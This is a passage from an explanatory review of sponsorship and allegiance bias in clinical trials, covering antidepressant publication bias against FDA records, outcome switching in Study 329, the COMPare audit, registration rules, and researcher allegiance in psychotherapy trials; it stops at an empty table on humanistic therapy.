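Oostrom first suspected that the effect came from trial design, according to Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect*. When she adjusted for each trial's length, size and dose, and for patients' age, sex, initial severity and dropout rate, the effect fell only from 0.17 to 0.16. It was also 0.16 when she compared only arms that gave a drug at the same dose.

She then tested whether sponsors chose conditions that suited their own drugs. For each drug, she estimated how efficacy varied with these features, then predicted each arm's efficacy from its features alone. If sponsors had picked favourable doses or patients, predicted efficacy would have been higher in sponsored arms. It was higher by only 0.006 standard deviations, about 4 per cent of the sponsorship effect.

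However, the confidence interval for that share runs from −38 to 45 per cent, so the sponsors' design choices could have worked against their own drugs or accounted for almost half the effect. The data also had gaps. For example, Oostrom had no figures on patients' sex for 45 per cent of the arms and filled in the average.

Oostrom's data left out many design choices. She mentions patients' other illnesses, their willingness to take the drug and how closely staff monitored them. She also did not test how quickly doctors raised the dose or whether patients had already failed to improve on the rival drug, both of which Heres and colleagues had criticised in antipsychotic trials. Because she compared trials of the same pair of drugs, her estimate excludes any advantage a company gains by choosing a weak rival drug.

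A dispute over the herbal remedy St John's wort shows how much the choice of patients might matter. In 1996 a meta-analysis without company funding found that the remedy worked better than placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later funded a trial that found it ineffective for major depression. A critic objected that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the remedy's strongest supporters did not expect it to help such people. Both findings could be correct, since they concern different patients. Oostrom could measure features such as initial severity, but her tests would have missed a subtler difference between patients.

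### Trials that never appeared

Publication bias can produce a sponsorship effect even when every trial is fair, if companies withhold disappointing results more often than other researchers do.

In Oostrom's data, among sponsored arms of the same drug in the same drug pair, an extra standard deviation of efficacy raised the probability of publication by 15 percentage points. Among unsponsored arms, the increase was 3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

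She also had results for 77 unpublished trials. In those that were not preregistered, the sponsorship effect was reversed, and sponsored drugs did about 0.18 standard deviations worse than the same drugs did without sponsorship. Adding all 77 to the published trials reduced the overall sponsorship effect by 20 per cent.

There were probably many more missing trials. To estimate how many, Oostrom searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US registry, for antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 that met her sample criteria. Of the 163 she found, 23 per cent had results in her data. She inferred that researchers had run about four trials for every one in her data, and recalculated the effect by adding extra copies of the unpublished trials.

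| Assumption about unpublished trials | Reduction in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|
| The 77 known trials are the only ones | 20% |
| Each of the 77 represents four trials | About 50% |
| There were four trials for every one in the whole sample, and all the missing ones resemble the 77 | About 90% |

The larger figures depend on three assumptions. First, Oostrom assumes that the sponsorship effect is the same in the trials nobody has seen as in the 77. Those 77 were found through regulators, registries and requests to companies, so they may not be typical. Second, she assumes that the registry lists every trial after 2005. Third, she assumes that her sample already includes every registered trial that will ever be published. If some of the missing trials are published later, or never enrolled any patients, the figure of four is too high.

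The 90 per cent scenario also applies a ratio from recent antidepressant trials to antipsychotics and to trials from the 1970s and 1980s. Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and notes that the standard errors are large. The calculation is better evidence for a large role for publication bias than for any particular percentage.

### Comparing journals with the regulator's files

Files held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow a more direct check. A company that wants approval for a drug must give the agency the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the protocols in advance, so the company can't conceal a trial or change its main outcome without the agency knowing. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compares these files with articles in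 medical journals. It updates a 2008 study of 74 placebo-controlled trials of 12 older antidepressants.

The FDA judged about half of the 74 older trials positive. Of the 37 it did not judge positive, only four were published in journals in a way that agreed with its verdict. Since 23 of the 74 trials were unpublished, at least ten of those 37 must have been published with a more favourable message than the FDA's verdict. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, asked whether the drugs' apparent benefit was an "evidence myth".

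The average effect size against placebo was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA files, so the published figure was about a third too high. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, using the FDA's data instead of the published data lowered the effect by 10 per cent for fluoxetine and 41 per cent for nefazodone. All the fluoxetine trials had published results, so the 10 per cent drop must come from differences between the articles and the FDA's data on the same trials.

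For the update, Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The agency judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published with their true result, six were not published, and two were published only as part of a joint analysis.

Five of the six missing trials concerned vilazodone. The FDA had seven trials of this drug, but a doctor who searched the journals would have found only the two positive ones. The joint analysis covered two trials of desvenlafaxine, neither of which had shown a significant benefit. It used a different method from the planned one to handle patients who dropped out, and reported a significant combined result. Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials using the results the FDA had reported and found no significant difference.

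The four newer drugs had an overall effect size of 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA files. The gap of 0.05 was half as large as for the older drugs, and it disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved. They found no selective publication for the two newest drugs. Because there were so few drugs and companies, one firm's publication policy can change these figures considerably.

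These comparisons show that negative results went unpublished from trials that companies had submitted to win approval. They do not show whether independent researchers withheld fewer, because the files contain no comparable set of independent trials. Oostrom made that comparison with a smaller and less complete set of unpublished trials, and found that publication depended on the result mainly for sponsored arms.

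The sponsorship effect Oostrom measured also shrank over time, from 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 to about 0.07 in later ones. It was close to zero in trials registered in advance, although the difference from unregistered trials was only weakly significant. The decline began around the time leading medical journals started to require registration, but Oostrom could not separate the influence of that requirement from that of a 2007 US law on reporting results or changing attitudes to unpublished trials.

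Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that researchers should abandon the idea of funding bias, partly because nobody has identified a clear mechanism. For antidepressants, the FDA files show that selective publication is one. It also helps to explain why Cochrane's reviewers found that industry-funded trials scored no worse on standard quality checks. Those checks assess one study at a time, and a well-run trial can still mislead readers if it was published only because its result was good.

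Publication bias may matter less for antipsychotics. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* describes selective reporting, again judged against FDA data, as strong in antidepressant trials but weak in antipsychotic ones. If publication bias explains the sponsorship effect, the effect should be smaller for antipsychotics. Oostrom's estimate for them was 0.09, but the confidence interval, from about −0.03 to 0.21, is compatible with no effect or with one as large as the antidepressant estimate.

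Heres and colleagues found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90 per cent of antipsychotic abstracts. Oostrom's result is consistent with this because Oostrom measured only relief of symptoms, while an abstract could also favour the sponsor's drug on side effects or by emphasising its best result.

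## Trial registration and audits of switched outcomes

The sponsorship effect in Oostrom's data shrank around the time medical journals began to require prospective registration, which means publicly recording a study's plan and main outcomes before the first participant enrols. A 1997 US law had created the ClinicalTrials.gov registry. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents several leading journals, announced that its members would consider a trial only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling anyone. The rule took effect in 2005, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) credits it with a substantial rise in registrations. In 2007 another US law, the FDA Amendments Act, required the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within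 12 months of completion.

A public registry entry shows that a trial exists, so outsiders can notice if its results never appear. They can also compare the planned outcomes with the published ones, which can expose outcome switching, the practice of reporting different main outcomes from those planned without saying so. Investigators may change their outcomes for good reasons, such as new evidence, but they are supposed to declare this in the paper.

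A registry entry must give the trial's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, locations, and primary and secondary outcomes. Investigators usually choose the number of patients based on the primary, or main, outcome. Hopewell and colleagues want authors to specify what they measure for each outcome, how they analyse it for each patient, how they combine patients' results, and when they measure. "Average change in the Hamilton depression score from the start to week eight" covers all four. Suppose an entry lists only "depression", and the team has two questionnaires, can report either the average change or the share of patients who improve by half, and sees patients at weeks four, six and eight. The team can then choose from 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 results, all consistent with the entry. Registry entries often allow such choices, so Hopewell and colleagues also ask for access to the full protocol and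 the statistical analysis plan.

### Study 329

The best-known case of outcome switching is Study 329, which SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), started in 1994, before any of these rules existed. For eight weeks, 275 depressed adolescents aged 12 to 18 took either the company's antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil), an older drug called imipramine, or a placebo. In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and colleagues reported that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" in this age group.

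GSK later had to hand over internal documents in a lawsuit. *Clinical trials and drug promotion* (Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield, 2008) used them to compare the protocol with the published paper. The p-values below are for paroxetine against placebo.

| Outcome | In the protocol | In the 2001 paper | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in total Hamilton score | Yes (primary) | Yes | 0.13 |
| Responders: Hamilton score halved, or 8 or less | Yes (primary) | Yes | 0.11 |
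| Depression scale of a diagnostic interview | Yes | Yes | 0.07 |
| Average clinician's rating of improvement | Yes | Yes | 0.09 |
| Everyday functioning checklist | Yes | No | 0.15 |
| Self-perception profile | Yes | No | 0.54 |
| Sickness impact scale | Yes | No | 0.46 |
| Relapse in the follow-on phase | Yes | No | 0.24 |
| Hamilton score of 8 or less | No | Yes | 0.02 |
| Depressed-mood item of the Hamilton scale | No | Yes | 0.001 |
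| Depressed-mood item of the interview | No | Yes | 0.05 |
| Clinician's rating in the top two categories | No | Yes | 0.02 |

Paroxetine did not do significantly better than placebo on any of the eight planned outcomes. The paper left out four of these and added four others, all favourable to paroxetine. The company had tested at least 19 unplanned outcomes, so the four favourable results came from at least 27 tested outcomes.

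The Hamilton mood item would remain significant even after a simple correction for 27 tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.002 (0.05 / 27). However, it is a single question from a scale whose total score showed no significant difference. Jureidini and colleagues also found no mention of it as an outcome in documents from before the company broke the blind and learned who had taken which drug. The interview's mood item first appears in documents at least eight months after that.

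The paper also conflated a planned outcome, response, with an unplanned one, a Hamilton score of 8 or less. A patient whose score fell from 24 to 12 counted as a responder under the protocol but did not meet the unplanned outcome. The paper stated that paroxetine had beaten placebo on response, but gave the figures for scores of 8 or less. Only the main results table reported all the included outcomes accurately, and it did not mark which ones were primary.

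Keller and colleagues replied to critics in 2003 that they believed paroxetine worked, and that the Hamilton scale had been the wrong measure. Jureidini and colleagues accept that investigators who believed this could search for better outcomes in good faith. They do not think this explains the confusion over response, or why Keller's group did not correct several flaws that peer reviewers had pointed out.

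Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol. The average Hamilton score fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference between paroxetine and placebo was 1.6 points, less than the 4 points the protocol had set as clinically meaningful. About 67 per cent of patients responded to paroxetine and 55 per cent to placebo, which was not a significant difference either. These results do not support the claim that paroxetine was effective, though they do not prove that it had no effect. Le Noury and colleagues found no discrepancies between their efficacy figures and those in the company's internal report, so the opposite conclusions about efficacy came from the choice of outcomes.

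The original paper had also understated the harms. Keller and colleagues reported suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in five patients on paroxetine and one on placebo, whereas Le Noury and colleagues counted eleven and two in their reanalysis. The company had mostly coded these events as "emotional lability", which obscured how serious they were. Le Noury and colleagues also included the period when patients were coming off the drugs, and they acknowledge that other reasonable choices would give different totals.

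Two of the reanalysts had competing interests. David Healy had testified for plaintiffs in cases about paroxetine, and a law firm suing GSK had paid Jon Jureidini for expert analysis. These interests matter little for the efficacy results, because the team followed the company's protocol and reproduced its figures. They matter more for the harms, which took judgement to assess, although the team coded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

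According to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025), GSK agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents. GSK has denied that the 2001 article on Study 329 is false or misleading. The journal attached an expression of concern to the article only on 30 September 2025, according to Gizmodo.

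### Heart trials before and after registration

If researchers often picked their best outcome after seeing the data, registration should make positive results rarer. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked for such a change in 55 large trials of drugs or supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8 per cent) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

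Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, about half might have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not name a primary outcome.

The registered trials all came later than the unregistered ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from other changes over time. Kaplan and Irvin rule out some other explanations. Investigators used placebos about equally often in both periods, and they publish nearly all trials of this size, so publication bias is unlikely to explain the fall. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become much more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin state that they cannot call registration the cause.

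Their list of trials gives two more reasons for caution. First, about half of the earlier trials measured surrogates such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the later ones. This difference does not explain the whole decline, because the success rate also fell among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Second, 12 of the 25 registered trials were first funded before the 1997 law created the registry. Some of them must have registered well after enrolment began, when registration offers weaker protection.

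Positive results also remain common elsewhere. *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,533 trials published in three leading journals between 2015 and 2019, long after the editors' rule. The primary outcome was positive in 82 per cent of industry-funded trials and 54 per cent of the others. Journals may prefer positive trials, so these rates are not directly comparable with Kaplan and Irvin's, but they make it unlikely that registration alone could cut the success rate from 57 to 8 per cent.

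### The COMPare audit

Registration can prevent outcome switching only if somebody compares the registry entry with the paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They used a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they could not find one, the registry entry from that time. One researcher listed the planned outcomes and searched for each in the paper and its appendices, a second checked the list, and a senior member of the team repeated the work. Each trial took one to seven hours. If the trial's authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

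| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
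| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

Altogether, authors left out 367 of 818 planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them. In 13 of the 67 trials, at least one planned primary outcome was missing from the paper. The differences between journals are less reliable than the totals because the *BMJ* and *Annals* figures come from only eight trials.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the publishing journal about each of the 58 trials with discrepancies. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish the letters it accepted. It left the trials' authors to reply, and most of them misunderstood what correct reporting requires.

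Among the editors who objected, those at *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said that they lacked space for every planned outcome, although papers in their journals had reported unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* editors also argued that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves. Editors at *Annals* called early registry entries vague and often out of date, and wrote that specifying outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship". They thought COMPare was treating any change of plan as bad science, but its rules allowed changes that authors declared.

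The *New England Journal* disputed specific COMPare findings about one hepatitis C trial. The planned outcome was whether patients were free of detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended, but the editors pointed to a result from the fourth week of treatment. Goldacre and colleagues also know of two mistakes by COMPare among the 756 discrepancies they recorded. In both cases, they had overlooked a result that the paper described in different words.

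These figures measure departures from the plan, which are not always attempts to make a treatment look better. Authors sometimes save secondary outcomes for a later article, and a missing outcome may have been favourable. The audit also did not compare industry-funded trials with others. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that comes closer to measuring bias. It covered 27 studies, and in the median study 31 per cent of trials had a mismatch on a primary outcome. Eight of the studies examined the direction of the changes and found that switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials they could assess. The reviewers thought this an underestimate, because they often could not see the omitted outcomes.

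### Compliance and recent audits

Many researchers still do not register their trials in advance, and not every journal requires it. Hopewell and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 53 of 82 surgical journals required prospective registration. Industry has a better record of posting results. In the sample Hughes and colleagues studied, 78 per cent of industry-funded trials (443 of 570) had results on ClinicalTrials.gov, compared with 41 per cent of the others (207 of 501). This may be partly because companies more often test new drugs, which are subject to stricter legal requirements.

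In *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain*, Rufato, Prado and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between sponsorship and outcome switching in trials of painkillers after wisdom-tooth removal. Only 70 of the 430 trials they collected had a registered protocol that the team could read, partly because the sample goes back to 1975. Of these, 27 (39 per cent) departed from their registered outcomes, 30 did not, and 13 were unclear. The most common discrepancy was a new secondary outcome.

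Excluding unclear cases, 10 of 21 sponsored trials and 12 of 23 unsponsored ones had a discrepancy. Rufato and colleagues found no significant association with sponsorship and suggest that the two kinds of trial are comparably reliable, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, a comparison of this size would have about an even chance of detecting the difference. The team also could not classify the 182 trials whose reports did not mention funding.

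Sponsored trials found a significant effect on pain in 87 per cent of cases, against 78 per cent for unsponsored trials, but this difference could be due to chance. The sponsored trials had also used a placebo, the easier comparison, far more often. Rufato and colleagues had planned to compare the size of the pain relief, a more sensitive test, but dropped this because the trials differed too much from one another. They declared the change in their paper.

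### What the 2025 guidelines ask about funders

The SPIRIT guidelines for trial protocols and the CONSORT guidelines for published reports, both updated in 2025, call for more detail than a registry entry gives. Under CONSORT, authors should give the registration number and date, say where readers can find the protocol and analysis plan, and explain any important change, including outcomes they had not planned. A new item calls for them to report how they defined and assessed harms. The protocol for Study 329 did not specify a system for coding harms, and the choice of system later helped to obscure suicidal behaviour.

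Both guidelines also call for a description of the funder's role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of the trial. Hopewell and colleagues ask authors to state whether the funder had the final decision on any of these, and what they did to limit its influence. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that investigators describe the funder's authority in the protocol, before anyone knows the results.

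Earlier papers often left out the funder's role. Hopewell and colleagues describe a review of 200 trials published in 2015. Of these, 178 named their funders, but only about half of those described what role the funders played. The reviewers also found undisclosed company funding in 26 of 54 trials that reported only non-profit funding. In a separate survey covering 200 trials paid for entirely by industry, authors said the funder had helped design 87 per cent of the trials and analyse the data in 73 per cent.

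Disclosing a funder's role does not make a trial independent. The CONSORT guide's examples of good reporting include a trial whose funder, the drug company Merck Sharp and Dohme, took part in the design, data collection, analysis, interpretation and writing. It is a good example because the authors stated this plainly. Readers then know to examine the design more closely, but they still have to find any flaws themselves.

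### Flaws that investigators can register in advance

Registration protects against changes to a trial's plan, but not against a plan that favours the sponsor. A company could register the sleeping-pill trial described earlier, including the half dose of the older drug, and follow its protocol exactly. It could also register the high doses of risperidone and the lenient non-inferiority margins in the antipsychotic trials. An auditor using COMPare's method would find nothing wrong with such a trial if its authors reported every planned outcome.

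SPIRIT asks investigators to explain their choice of comparator, so an ethics committee or outside expert can challenge their reasoning before the trial starts. However, the guideline is not intended to prescribe how trials should be designed, and an investigator can meet the requirement with a poor reason.

Among the trials that Hughes and colleagues examined, those with industry funding were more often double-blind, which is a strength. They also more often used the easier tests described earlier, placebos and surrogate outcomes, which registration does not prevent because investigators can register them openly. Companies may also have started with more promising drugs, so the gap between 82 and 54 per cent does not measure bias. Still, it shows that a large difference in favourable results can persist in journals that require registration.

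## Psychotherapy trials and the investigator's preferred therapy

Many talking therapies are tested by the people who invented them. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou (2015) examined 1,198 trials in *Disclosure of researcher allegiance in meta-analyses and randomised controlled trials of psychotherapy*. In 532 of them, at least one author had developed a therapy being tested. Inventors may earn money from training courses, manuals, books and lectures (*Improving the methodological quality of randomized clinical trials assessing psychotherapy*). Even if they earn nothing, their reputation depends partly on the result.

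Therapists also have preferences, which blinding cannot remove. Some investigators ask the same therapists to deliver both treatments, so that differences in therapists' skill don't favour either one. But a therapist may still believe in only one of the treatments. *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?* (Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues, 2013) found 39 such trials. Only one had measured which therapy its therapists preferred, and five others had tried to recruit therapists with balanced preferences. In one trial for post-traumatic stress, all the therapists favoured cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on patients' habits of thought and behaviour. The investigators acknowledged asking them to deliver a rival treatment that the therapists considered ineffective.

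*Biases in research*, by Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues, describes a later trial that compared cognitive therapy with supportive therapy for borderline personality disorder. The therapists all held a diploma in CBT. They attended three two-day workshops on cognitive therapy but had only ten hours of role-play for supportive therapy. The two treatments did not differ significantly on the main outcome. The investigators also ran 39 tests on secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. Six of these favoured cognitive therapy, and the investigators emphasised those six in their conclusion.

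A trial with adolescents who had post-traumatic stress shows how researchers' preference can shape the rival treatment. Therapists in the CBT group trained for five days with Edna Foa, a leading expert on the condition. Those in the psychodynamic group, whose approach looks for unresolved inner conflicts, trained for two days with one of the study's authors. The protocol also barred the psychodynamic therapists from addressing the trauma directly, although established psychodynamic treatments for post-traumatic stress do address it. Because this restriction was part of the protocol, checking whether therapists followed the protocol would not have revealed the problem.

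Leichsenring and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their argument, so the examples do not show how common such flaws are. The team may also have its own preferences. One member worked at the International Psychoanalytic University in Berlin, and in both trials the disadvantaged therapy was a rival of CBT.

### Inferring a preference from the published paper

Researchers who study allegiance usually infer it from the trial's published report, a method called reprint analysis. Dragioti and colleagues used a six-point scale.

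| Score | What the coders looked for | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | An author developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists | 74 |
| 4 | An author developed the therapy but did not train or supervise the therapists | 458 |
| 3 | An author advocated the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists | 85 |
| 2 | An author advocated the therapy only, or one therapy had better-trained or more experienced therapists | 88 |
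| 1 | The paper explained one therapy more fully than the other | 88 |
| 0 | No sign of a preference | 142 |
| Unclear | Too little information | 263 |

Any score above 0 counted as allegiance, and 793 trials (66 per cent) qualified. This threshold puts the inventor of a therapy in the same category as a team that merely described one treatment at greater length.

Falkenström and colleagues scored each treatment separately on a scale from 0 to 3. They could give a treatment a 3 because an author had developed it, because the paper cited research in which it had outperformed another treatment, or because the paper described it in detail over at least ten lines. They then subtracted the lowest score in the trial from every score. If three treatments scored 3, 3 and 1, their relative scores were 2, 2 and 0. A trial whose two treatments both scored 3 therefore counted as balanced.

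Raters using these scales can mistake a correct reading of the evidence for prejudice. If one therapy is better, some published research will favor it, and a well-informed investigator will cite that research. For 388 of the 793 allegiant trials, Dragioti and colleagues found the evidence of allegiance in the investigators' own earlier research, which the paper cited. Investigators also usually write the paper after seeing the results, so a surprising success may make the introduction more enthusiastic. Raters can also miss allegiance when a committed researcher writes a neutral paper.

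Maddox and Berle (2024), in *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, prefer reprint analysis to interviews because researchers may not recognise their bias or may not want to admit it. Yoder and colleagues (2019), in *Researcher allegiance in research on psychosocial interventions*, note that the field has no generally accepted measure of researcher allegiance.

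Investigators rarely declare an allegiance. Of the 793 allegiant trials, 25 (3 per cent) mentioned it, one listed it as a possible conflict of interest, and one tested whether it had affected the results, while 563 named their funders. The 3 per cent figure depends on a strict definition. Dragioti and colleagues counted only papers that used the word "allegiance" or a related term, so a paper could state that its first author had invented the therapy and still not count. Developers do not seem to have been more open than other allegiant investigators, since they accounted for 16 of the 25 disclosures but also for two-thirds of the allegiant trials.

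Meta-analyses did somewhat better. Of 146 that included at least one allegiant trial, 25 mentioned allegiance and six analysed its effect.

### From 69 per cent to 7 per cent

The best-known estimate of the link between allegiance and results comes from *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues, 1999), which reviewed 29 studies that compared treatments. It measured allegiance by reprint analysis, ratings by colleagues who knew the researcher well, and the researchers' ratings of themselves. Together the three measures explained 69 per cent of the variance in outcomes. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) later pooled 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.262, which when squared gives about 7 per cent of the variance.

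Comparing shares of variance exaggerates the gap between these figures, because each share is the square of a correlation. If allegiance explains 69 per cent of the variance, the correlation is √0.69, or 0.83. This is about three times 0.262, although the share of variance is ten times as large. If one therapy's advantage over another varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.2, a rise of one standard deviation in allegiance goes with an advantage that is larger by 0.17 when the correlation is 0.83 and by 0.05 when it is 0.262.

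Luborsky and colleagues also combined three measures. The two new ones agreed only moderately, so each could pick up something the other missed. Combining measures also increases the variance explained by chance, but this accounts for little of the total explained. In a sample of 29, three measures unrelated to the results would explain about 3/28, or 11 per cent, of the variance on average.

The allegiance ratings may partly reflect the trial results. Colleagues who rate a researcher have probably read that researcher's trials, and they may infer a preference from the therapy that did better. However, Munder and colleagues found in 2013 that the correlation between allegiance and outcome was similar whichever type of allegiance measure a meta-analysis had used, so such inferences probably do not fully explain the correlation.

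Luborsky's figure also comes from a single set of studies. Such figures vary a great deal, so an average over 30 meta-analyses is a better guide than any one of them. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* cites a meta-analysis of treatments for childhood disorders in which allegiance accounted for all of the estimated true variation between trials. Maddox and Berle describe a 2010 meta-analysis by David Tolin in which CBT kept its advantage after adjustment for allegiance.

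Even a modest correlation can matter, because therapies often differ little in effect. In the trials that Falkenström and colleagues studied, each extra point of relative allegiance was associated with a 0.10 standard deviation larger difference between treatments (interval 0.05 to 0.15). For a treatment with the maximum lead of three points, that would be a difference of 0.3 in its favour. In *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders*, Goldberg and Tucker reanalysed 60 comparisons across which mindfulness-based treatments had outperformed other psychological treatments by an average of 0.13. They found no evidence of an advantage in comparisons where the investigators had no preference or balanced ones.

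### Two tests of the cause

All these figures are correlations, which could also arise if researchers prefer the better therapy. Munder and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways.

*Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011) examined whether the correlation between allegiance and outcome depended on a trial's methods. If researchers simply prefer therapies that work, the correlation should be similar in careful and careless trials, but if their preference distorts results, it should be stronger in careless ones. The team collected 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress from 48 studies. They rated features such as random assignment, outcome assessment, the number of patients per therapist, and whether both treatments were equally serious and complete. The correlation was stronger where methods were weaker, as the bias explanation predicts.

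The team also tested whether a specific flaw could link preference to outcome. Their data were consistent with the preferred therapy having better conceptual quality than its rival, and with this advantage improving its relative results. Conceptual quality means, roughly, whether a treatment rests on established principles and has a proper manual. The psychodynamic therapy that avoided the trauma would be an example of a rival with poor conceptual quality.

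But a therapy may have clearer principles and a fuller manual because it is the better therapy, in which case the same chain would fit the selection explanation. The researchers in the original trials also chose their own methods, so the weaker trials may have differed from the stronger ones in other ways, such as being older or testing newer treatments.

The second test was the 2012 study by Munder and colleagues described earlier, which assumed that the therapies it compared were equally effective. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of all therapies for post-traumatic stress. *Do all psychological treatments really work the same in posttraumatic stress disorder?* criticises a 2008 meta-analysis that had found no differences. It argues that therapies that do not address patients' traumatic memories are either less effective or not yet sufficiently studied. The 2012 study avoided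 most of this dispute by including only trauma-focused therapies. In a later meta-analysis, Tran and Gregor describe the earlier evidence as suggesting that CBT and various trauma-focused treatments are about equally effective.

Allegiance still explained 12 per cent of the variance in results, which counts against selection. But treatments that are equally effective on average may differ in particular versions or for particular patients, and researchers may know which version suits which patients. The results of the 29 comparisons also varied little, so 12 per cent of that variation is a small amount. The study also could not separate bias from more skilful delivery of the preferred therapy. Its conclusion that allegiance is a causal factor and a threat to validity is therefore stronger than its data support.

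### Results that do not fit

In some groups of trials the correlation is weak or absent. Gaffan and colleagues (1995), in *Researcher Allegiance and Meta-Analysis*, reanalysed 28 studies of cognitive therapy for depression and found that allegiance predicted about half of the therapy's advantage over other treatments. In 37 similar studies published between 1987 and 1994, allegiance predicted none of it. Gaffan and colleagues suggest that both the advantage and the allegiance were large in the early years and then declined. This may not apply to psychotherapy in general, since half of the trials in which Falkenström and colleagues found an association date from 2002 or later.

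Maddox and Berle found no association between researcher allegiance and outcome in 17 trials that compared cognitive processing therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress, with another active treatment. However, the researchers in most of these trials showed little or no allegiance to the therapy, so there was little variation in allegiance that could have affected the results.

*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect*, which shares its lead author with the disclosure study, covers 240 trials from 30 Cochrane meta-analyses. The trials all compared a therapy with a control condition, such as a waiting list or usual care, rather than with another psychotherapy. The measure is a ratio of odds ratios, in which a value above 1 means the therapy looked better in allegiant trials than in non-allegiant ones.

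| Trials included | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.31 | 1.03 to 1.66 |
| CBT | 1.07 | 0.85 to 1.34 |
| An author developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists | 2.39 | 1.15 to 4.99 |
| Investigators checked how therapists delivered the therapy | 0.99 | 0.62 to 1.56 |
| Investigators did not check | 1.54 | 1.01 to 2.35 |

To see what 1.31 means, suppose that 30 per cent of patients recover without treatment, and that a therapy doubles the odds of recovery in trials by neutral investigators. About 46 per cent of treated patients would recover in those trials, compared with about 53 per cent in trials by allegiant investigators. The figure of 1.31 is an average, and results varied considerably across the 30 meta-analyses. In 12 of them, the therapy did better in the non-allegiant trials.

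The lack of a clear effect for CBT may mean its researchers have learned to run better trials, though the study found no link between type of therapy and trial quality. The figures on checking are also hard to interpret, because checks might prevent an enthusiastic investigator from neglecting the details or ensure that outsiders deliver the therapy as well as its inventor does. Falkenström and colleagues doubt that such checks can detect a therapist who follows the manual without conviction. About 70 per cent of the trials they reviewed had formally checked whether therapists followed the manual, and only one reported a problem.

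#### Humanistic therapy

Humanistic therapy relies on an empathic relationship between therapist and patient, and focuses on the patient's own experience. A German scientific board found the evidence for it insufficient, and accredited psychotherapists in Germany cannot claim reimbursement for it. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (2025) re-examined 50 of the studies the board had considered, all comparing humanistic therapy with another kind. Many investigators had used humanistic therapy as the control treatment and preferred the alternative, so the team expected these preferences to have made humanistic therapy look worse.

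| Outcome | Disadvantage of humanistic therapy where investigators preferred the rival | Disadvantage where they did not, or it was unclear | p |
|---|---|---|---|
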